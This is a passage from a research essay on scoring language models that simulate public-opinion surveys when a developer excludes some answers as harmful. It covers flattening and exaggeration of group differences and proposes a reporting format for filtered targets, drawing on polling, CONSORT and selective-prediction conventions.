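| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.62 | 0.60 | 5 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.23 | 0.58 | 1 | not given |

All three models did worse on Republicans, even after Huang and Lee controlled for the other five characteristics. On a second question, about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, the gaps between groups were smaller, and the models made their largest errors on people aged 56 and over rather than Republicans.

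A developer might want to exclude disagreement about vaccine safety as medical misinformation. GPT-5.4-mini never predicted disagreement, as if a filter had succeeded, but it also never predicted the neutral answer, which developers have no obvious reason to suppress. The two missing categories account for at least 0.30 of total variation, of which disagreement contributes only 0.04. Huang and Lee used each model's most frequent answer over ten runs, which could hide a rare answer, but the predictions varied just as little when they used a single run per respondent.

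Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in the opposite direction. It predicted disagreement more than eight times as often as people expressed it, which a filter against vaccine scepticism can't explain. The model also had the widest partisan gap, so it probably attributed far too much scepticism to Republicans. A developer who estimated ε from its simulated answers would conclude that the filter removes a third of the public, when it removes 4 percent.

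### Flattening and caricature

Researchers disagree about whether models understate or exaggerate group differences. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models make American groups look too similar. Its models kept differences in circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most of all for religion and ethnic origin. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models exaggerate group differences in the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person's group predicts their answer, the median for Claude Sonnet was about 0.15 higher than for real people in both surveys. Ratto found both errors, depending on the topic.

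*Cultural Divergence Preservation* shows that the prompt can determine whether a model understates or exaggerates the differences between countries. It measures the average JS divergence between each country's answers and the average of all countries, then divides the model's figure by the human one. The model understates the differences if the result is below 100 percent and exaggerates them if it is above. The table gives results for Qwen3.5 27B on six World Values Survey questions in six countries.

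| What the prompt contained | JS divergence from each country, bits | Share of human differences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439% |
| Profile expanded from a one-line persona | 0.123 | 61% |
| Detailed persona drawn from a fixed list of traits | 0.085 | 27% |

The detailed personas fit each country best but understated the differences between countries. Across four models and two questionnaires, they produced differences 14 to 59 percent as large as those among human respondents, while prompts that named only the country produced differences 184 to 501 percent as large. The understatement may come partly from the personas themselves, because the method drew their traits from the same list for every country.

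Ordinary fit scores miss this because countries differ from one another much less than models differ from people. Erasing all differences between countries in the human World Values Survey data produced an error only 9.3 percent as large as the median error of the real models. The researchers' own measure can also miss errors, since it could stay at 100 percent if two countries' answers were swapped.

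A deliberate filter can shrink or enlarge the differences between groups. On the question about executives, the JS divergence between the American and Iraqi answers is 0.26 bits in the full survey and 0.005 bits in the filtered one. A model that matched the filtered targets exactly would therefore keep about 2 percent of the difference, less than any of the methods above. But suppose one group splits 50, 30 and 20 percent across three answers and another splits 30, 50 and 20 percent. Excluding the third answer raises the total variation between them from 0.20 to 0.25, because both groups chose that answer equally often and rescaling enlarges the differences that remain.

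### Separating exclusion from other errors

None of these comparisons shows that deliberate exclusion caused the errors, because they test finished models against surveys without a matching model whose developer removed nothing. Comparing groups helps separate the causes, as it does with collapse. Flattening makes an answer more common in groups where it is rare, which exclusion never does, while caricature makes it more common in groups where it is already widespread.

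Researchers could plot the share of each group that the model predicts will give an answer against the share that gave it in the survey, with one point per group. An accurate model produces a line through zero with a slope of 1, and a model that completely excludes the answer produces a flat line at zero. A flat line above zero indicates flattening, where the model misses the differences between groups, and a slope above 1 indicates caricature, where it exaggerates them. Sampling error in the survey shares makes the line look flatter than it should, so with only 20 or 50 people per group, an accurate model could appear to flatten differences.

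The plot requires individual survey records with weights and group labels, because its points can't be calculated from published national totals. It also requires repeated replies from the model for each group, including refusals, because some models refuse to answer as members of certain groups more often than as members of other groups. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused more often when asked to answer as a very religious person.

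A flat line at zero could also come from a model that never gives any unpopular answer. Researchers could help rule this out by drawing the same plot for the controls proposed for the training experiment, an unfiltered copy of the model and equally rare harmless answers. The developer's list of excluded answers, dated before the test, would show which lines should be flat. Researchers could also ask the filtered model to estimate the excluded view's share in each group, as well as in the public, to see whether its estimates reflect the differences between groups. If it gives 7.6 percent for both groups in the example, they don't, and removing the filter would not make the model represent the groups accurately.

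## Reporting results so that the removed share stays visible

Pollsters, medical researchers and statisticians also leave people and answers out of their results, and they have conventions for reporting what they left out. An evaluator can apply most of these conventions to a filtered survey with small changes.

### Printing the people left out

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) tabulates results from an American survey about AI. Each question has a "No answer" line, which counts online respondents who skipped the question and telephone respondents who refused to answer or said they didn't know. "Not sure" has its own line if it was one of the listed options. For example, 13 percent were not sure what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years, and less than 0.5 percent gave no answer.

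Pew's way of reporting questions it asked only some respondents is closer to a deliberate filter. It asked only chatbot users how often they used chatbots, then reported the results both for users and for all adults. Among the 2,605 users, 8 percent said "almost constantly" and 31 percent chose the least frequent option. Among all adults, the figures were 4 and 15 percent, with an extra line for the 51 percent who did not use chatbots.

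An evaluator could print a filtered target in the same way. In the running example, the column for respondents who gave an allowed answer would contain 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 percent. The column for all respondents would contain 40, 30 and 20 percent, plus a line for the 10 percent who chose the excluded answer.

Pew also replaces percentages below 0.5 with an asterisk, but readers of a model's results need the actual figure, because KL(P‖Q) is finite if the model gives the excluded answer 0.4 percent of the time and infinite if it never does.

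### Categories that add up

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) publishes rules for counting who took part in a survey. Its committees compared more than two dozen existing schemes and found no two exactly alike. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023) sorts everyone in a sample into exactly one of four categories: people who completed an interview, eligible people who did not, people whose eligibility is unknown, and people who were not eligible. The counts therefore add up to the whole sample.

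The guide defines six response rates. Suppose a sample of 1,000 people contains 500 complete interviews, 50 partial ones, 300 eligible people without an interview and 150 people whose eligibility is unknown. The strictest definition gives 50 percent (500 out of 1,000). The most generous one counts partial interviews as responses and leaves out people of unknown eligibility, which gives about 65 percent (550 out of 850). AAPOR therefore considers it unacceptable to state only that "the response rate is X", and requires researchers to name the definition they used.

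A total variation score reported alone is just as ambiguous. The inflated model, which gives the excluded answer 55 percent of the time, scores 0.45 against the full target, 0.55 against the filtered target and 0 if the evaluator renormalises both distributions. An evaluator should therefore state which comparison produced the score.

Reports should also divide a model's replies into allowed answers, excluded answers, refusals, and replies that match none of the options, with shares that add up to 100 percent. If 45 percent of replies are allowed answers, 5 percent are excluded answers, and 50 percent are refusals, the excluded share is 5 percent of all replies but 10 percent of the answers. Readers can calculate both figures if they have the share for every category.

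### Exclusions with reasons

Medical journals have a guideline for reporting randomised trials called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). The current version, the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, has a 30-item checklist and a diagram showing how many participants entered and left each stage of a trial. According to the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, researchers should give these counts for each treatment group, because differences between groups in who is missing can indicate bias.

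The guideline also distinguishes participants lost to follow-up, which researchers often can't prevent, from those they chose to exclude. Researchers have to give the exact reason for each exclusion, and "protocol deviation" is not specific enough.

A survey with a filtered target can lose respondents in two ways. If 1,050 people see a question, 50 may say "don't know" and 100 may choose an answer that the developer excludes, which leaves 900 in the target. A diagram would show the 50 and the 100 separately for each demographic group. The label "harmful answers removed" would be too vague, because readers could not tell which views it covered.

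There is some evidence that the diagram helps. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of trials in general medical journals, which found that articles with a diagram reported what happened to participants much more thoroughly. The diagram may not be the cause, since careful researchers may be more likely to draw one. Researchers also don't always follow guidelines. Another review found that 38 percent of 622 trials in leading anaesthesiology journals did not report explicitly whether they were blinded, that is, whether the people involved were kept from knowing who received which treatment.

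Researchers should also say which analyses they planned before seeing the data. They often add sensitivity analyses, which repeat the main analysis under different assumptions to see whether the result changes. For a survey filter, this means repeating the evaluation with stricter and looser filters. Doing so is most useful when people disagree about which views to remove, as they do about the view that nationals should have priority when jobs are scarce. If nobody disputes which views to remove, changing the filter only changes what the evaluation measures.

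### Bounds on what people would have said

When answers are missing, statisticians can report the whole range of results that the missing answers would allow. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply it to election polls. If a share r of the population would respond to a poll, and a share m of those respondents favour a candidate, the candidate's support in the population is between

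m r and m r + (1 − r).

The lower end of the range is the candidate's support if no nonrespondents support them, and the upper end is their support if all nonrespondents do. The width of the range is the share of people who would not respond.

One of their examples is a 2024 poll of 1,532 American voters in which 49 percent chose Donald Trump, 41 percent chose Joe Biden and 10 percent didn't know or refused to say. Pollsters usually drop the last group and rescale, which gives Trump 54.4 percent. If we instead treat the last group's preferences as unknown but assume everyone favours one of the two candidates, Trump's support among the people polled is between 49 and 59 percent.

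The bounds are very wide when most people are missing. Only about 1.4 percent of the voters the pollsters called took part, so without any knowledge of the rest, Trump's support could be anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. Dominitz and Manski therefore show how to narrow the range with partial knowledge of the nonrespondents.

In a filtered survey, the evaluator knows how many people chose the excluded answer, so removing that answer creates no need for bounds on the full target. The evaluator doesn't know what those people would have said if the questionnaire had offered only the allowed answers. In the running example, the first answer would have had between 40 and 50 percent, the second between 30 and 40, and the third between 20 and 30. Each range is as wide as the excluded mass, ε. The filtered target lies within these ranges, and so does the shifted model, which moves the whole excluded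 tenth to the third answer. The allowed distributions within these ranges are exactly those that tie for the lowest total variation from the full target.

A range is inconvenient for readers who want a single estimate. *Partial Identification of Mean Achievement in ILSA Studies* (2025), which applies bounds to students who miss international tests, acknowledges this and discusses the midpoint as an estimate. *Bounding MrP* (2026), which applies them to regional estimates of public opinion, notes that the range has no natural centre. With three or more answers, the midpoints add up to more than 100 percent, so they don't form a distribution. In the running example they are 45, 35 and 25 percent, which add up to 105. An evaluator could split the excluded tenth equally, which gives 43.3, 33.3 and 23.3 percent, but nothing in the survey supports preferring this to the filtered target.

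### Accuracy and the share of cases answered

Some systems can decline to answer questions they would probably get wrong. Researchers in selective prediction evaluate such systems by coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, explain why one number is not enough by comparing a model that answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right with one that answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. The second model gives more wrong answers (8 percent of all questions against 0.05 percent) but also far more right ones (72 percent against 4.95 percent). These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99 percent if it answered only the 5 percent of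 questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare systems at the same coverage.

For a filtered survey, the coverage of the target is 1 − ε, where ε is the share removed. If one developer excludes 5 percent of respondents and another excludes 30 percent, and each reports a divergence from its own filtered target, readers can't tell which model is better until someone scores both on the same allowed set. The analogy with a system that abstains is limited, because such a system should abstain when it is likely to be wrong, while a developer removes answers because of their content. Higher coverage is therefore not always better.

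A report should also give coverage for each group. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* tested deferring cases when several models disagreed in rating interviews for depression. This kept 71 percent of participants overall, but only 53 percent of those who had screened positive on a questionnaire (24 of 45), compared with 79 percent of those who had screened negative (82 of 104).

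### Wu and Bodhwani's minimum standard

In October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani proposed a minimum reporting standard for all research on pluralistic alignment. Every result should state:

- the objective, such as matching a population's distribution of answers;
- the population, and the sampling frame from which its members came;
- how the researchers collected people's judgments and the possible responses;
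- how they obtained the model's responses or probabilities;
- which metric tests the claim.

Researchers who draw conclusions about subgroups should report the number of people in each group and the uncertainty alongside the overall scores. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend reporting details such as the order of the options, the normalisation and the number of samples. They recommend checking whether a model gives zero probability to a credible answer.

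These rules would resolve many of the ambiguities in existing benchmarks, but a developer with a filtered target could follow them without revealing how much the filter removed. For the inflated model, the developer could report that the objective is to match American adults, the respondents were randomly sampled, one answer to the survey question is excluded, the probabilities are token probabilities normalised over the three allowed answers, and the total variation is 0. That report would include everything the rules require, even though the model gives the prejudiced answer in more than half of its replies.

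The standard doesn't require the developer to say who chose the exclusions, what share of respondents they affect, how often the model gives excluded answers or refuses, or what the lowest possible score is. The check for zero probabilities doesn't make up for this, since the inflated model passes it by giving every allowed answer some of the time. If the evaluator uses the full survey instead, the filtered model fails because of an omission the developer intended.

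### A report format for filtered targets

The format below adds the missing information. Most of its parts are established practice in other fields or in existing benchmarks, but the combination is a new proposal that no benchmark covered so far uses. The table shows which parts are established and which are new.

| Line | What the developer reports | Established practice | New proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
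| 1. Rule | Which answers are excluded and why, who decided, and whether they decided before the test | Medical researchers give reasons for exclusions and say which analyses they planned | Name whoever set the rule |
| 2. Excluded mass | ε for everyone and for each group, with sample sizes and standard errors | Pollsters print the share of people outside a question's base; medical researchers count exclusions by group | Treat a removed view as a share to print |
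| 3. Model replies | Percentages of allowed answers, excluded answers, refusals and unusable replies | Pollsters use categories that add up to the whole sample; some benchmarks report model refusals | Give excluded answers their own category |
| 4. Fit inside the allowed set | Divergence after renormalising both the survey and the model | Many benchmarks renormalise both sides | Always print it with lines 2 and 3 |
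| 5. Fit to the full survey | Divergence from the full target, next to the floor | Benchmarks report the divergence | Print the floor |
| 6. Other filters | Lines 2 to 5 with a stricter and a looser filter | Medical researchers run sensitivity analyses; selective prediction compares results at different coverage | Vary the excluded answers |

The floor in line 5 needs no new data for total variation or Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, because it depends only on ε.

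### The format filled in

To fill in the format for the running example, suppose 1,000 people answered the question, 800 from a larger group and 200 from a smaller one. Forty people in the larger group and 60 in the smaller one chose the fourth answer. These numbers are invented, and the standard errors assume a simple random sample.

In line 1, the developer might state that an outside panel judged the fourth answer to be prejudiced and excluded it before anyone tested the models. In line 2, the developer would report an excluded mass of 10 percent overall (standard error 0.9 points), 5 percent for the larger group (standard error 0.8 points), and 30 percent for the smaller group (standard error 3.2 points).

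The next table contains the other lines for the four models. The stricter filter also excludes the third answer, which raises the excluded mass to 30 percent. The looser filter excludes nothing.

| Line | Filtered | Unfiltered | Shifted | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Allowed answers, percent of replies | 100 | 90 | 100 | 45 |
| 3. Excluded answers, percent of replies | 0 | 10 | 0 | 55 |
| 3. Refusals and unusable replies, percent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
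| 4. Total variation inside the allowed set | 0 | 0 | 0.078 | 0 |
| 5. Total variation from the full target (floor 0.100) | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.450 |
| 5. JS divergence from the full target, bits (floor 0.052) | 0.052 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.179 |
| 6. Stricter filter: excluded answers, percent of replies | 22 | 30 | 30 | 65 |
| 6. Stricter filter: total variation inside the allowed set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
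| 6. Looser filter: total variation | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.450 |

Line 2 shows that the filter removes six times as large a share of the smaller group's answers as of the larger group's. No change to the model could eliminate this difference.

Line 3 shows that the unfiltered and inflated models break the developer's rule, although both score perfectly on line 4. A zero on line 3 is informative only if the reader knows how many replies the evaluator collected. Ruling out a true rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 replies without an excluded answer.

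The refusal row is zero for all four models. A model that refused whenever it would have given the excluded answer would look the same as the filtered model on line 4, but its refusals would show up in the refusal row.

The shifted model gives the third answer too often. Line 4 shows this error, but total variation on line 5 does not, because the model is exactly at the floor. Its JS divergence is only 0.005 bits above the floor. Line 5 is better for detecting the inflated model, whose total variation is 0.35 above the floor. The unfiltered model scores below the floor because it gives excluded answers.

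Line 6 shows what happens if the developer chooses a stricter filter after seeing the results. The shifted model's error disappears from line 4 because the answer it gives too often is no longer in the allowed set. All four models then score perfectly on that line, although none of them has changed. The total variation floor rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and every model gives an excluded answer in at least 22 percent of its replies. The evaluator can calculate these rows from the original replies, as long as the models were given every survey option. To find out how well a model could follow the stricter rule, the developer would have to train a new copy.

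The evaluator should report lines 3 to 5 for each group as well as for the public as a whole, because a model can give the excluded answer at the right overall rate while attributing it to the wrong groups.

### Practical objections

Publishing the excluded answers could spread the views that the developer wanted to suppress. This risk is small for multiple-choice surveys, because pollsters and benchmarks usually already publish the questions with all their options. It is larger for free text, where the excluded replies may contain slurs or persuasive falsehoods that nobody has published before. A developer could describe those replies without quoting them and show the originals only to an auditor.

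The developer could also merge all the excluded answers into one line. AAPOR lets researchers merge categories as long as they clearly define the merged categories and readers can still calculate the standard rates. Here, readers could still use the merged line to calculate ε, the fit inside the allowed set, and the floors for total variation and JS divergence, but not the Wasserstein floor, which depends on where each excluded answer is on the scale.

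A vague description of the removed views would make the filter harder to challenge. If a developer put disapproval of sex between unmarried adults under "harmful content", the size of ε would be the only sign that the filter had removed a common moral opinion.

Another objection is that figures for small groups can expose individuals. If a survey includes 12 members of a religious minority and all of them chose the excluded answer, an excluded mass of 100 percent reveals the opinion of any member known to have taken part. Leaving out that figure may not help. In the example above, a reader who knows that 100 people chose the excluded answer and that 40 of them belong to the larger group can subtract to find that the other 60 belong to the smaller group. The developer would have to merge the small group with another or withhold at least two figures.

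Merging the two groups in the example would hide the 30 percent and leave only the overall 10 percent. Merging loses little when a group is very small, because its estimate is so imprecise. In a group of 20 people, an excluded mass of 30 percent has a standard error of about 10 points. Figures for larger groups don't identify anyone, but readers may still use them to support a stereotype. Printing the 70 percent who did not give the answer next to the 30 percent who did would make that harder but would not prevent it.

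Finally, many readers want one number, especially on a leaderboard. The AAPOR Council has cautioned that no single number reflects the total quality of a survey, and Zhang and colleagues point out that any single score for a system that can abstain assigns a value to abstaining, even if nobody states it. One solution is to state that value, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does with a score in which each correct answer earns 1 − τ points, each wrong answer loses τ points, and abstaining earns zero. With τ = 0.5, the model that answers 80 percent of questions averages 0.32 points per question, and the one that answers 5 percent averages 0.02. With τ = 0.95, the averages are −0.04 and 0.002, so the model that answers fewer questions scores higher.

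A developer could combine lines 3 and 4 in a similar way, by adding c times the share of excluded answers to the total variation inside the allowed set. The filtered model scores 0 for any c. The unfiltered model scores 0.10c and the shifted model scores 0.078, so the shifted model ranks higher only if c is above 0.78. If c is below about 0.14, even the inflated model ranks above the shifted one. Survey data can't determine the right value of c, and anyone publishing a leaderboard based on this score would have to report c and apply the same filter to every model.

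A short label would need no weight. For the shifted model, it could read "total variation 0.078 inside the allowed set, 10 percent of respondents excluded, excluded answers in 0 percent of replies", which fits in one leaderboard row.
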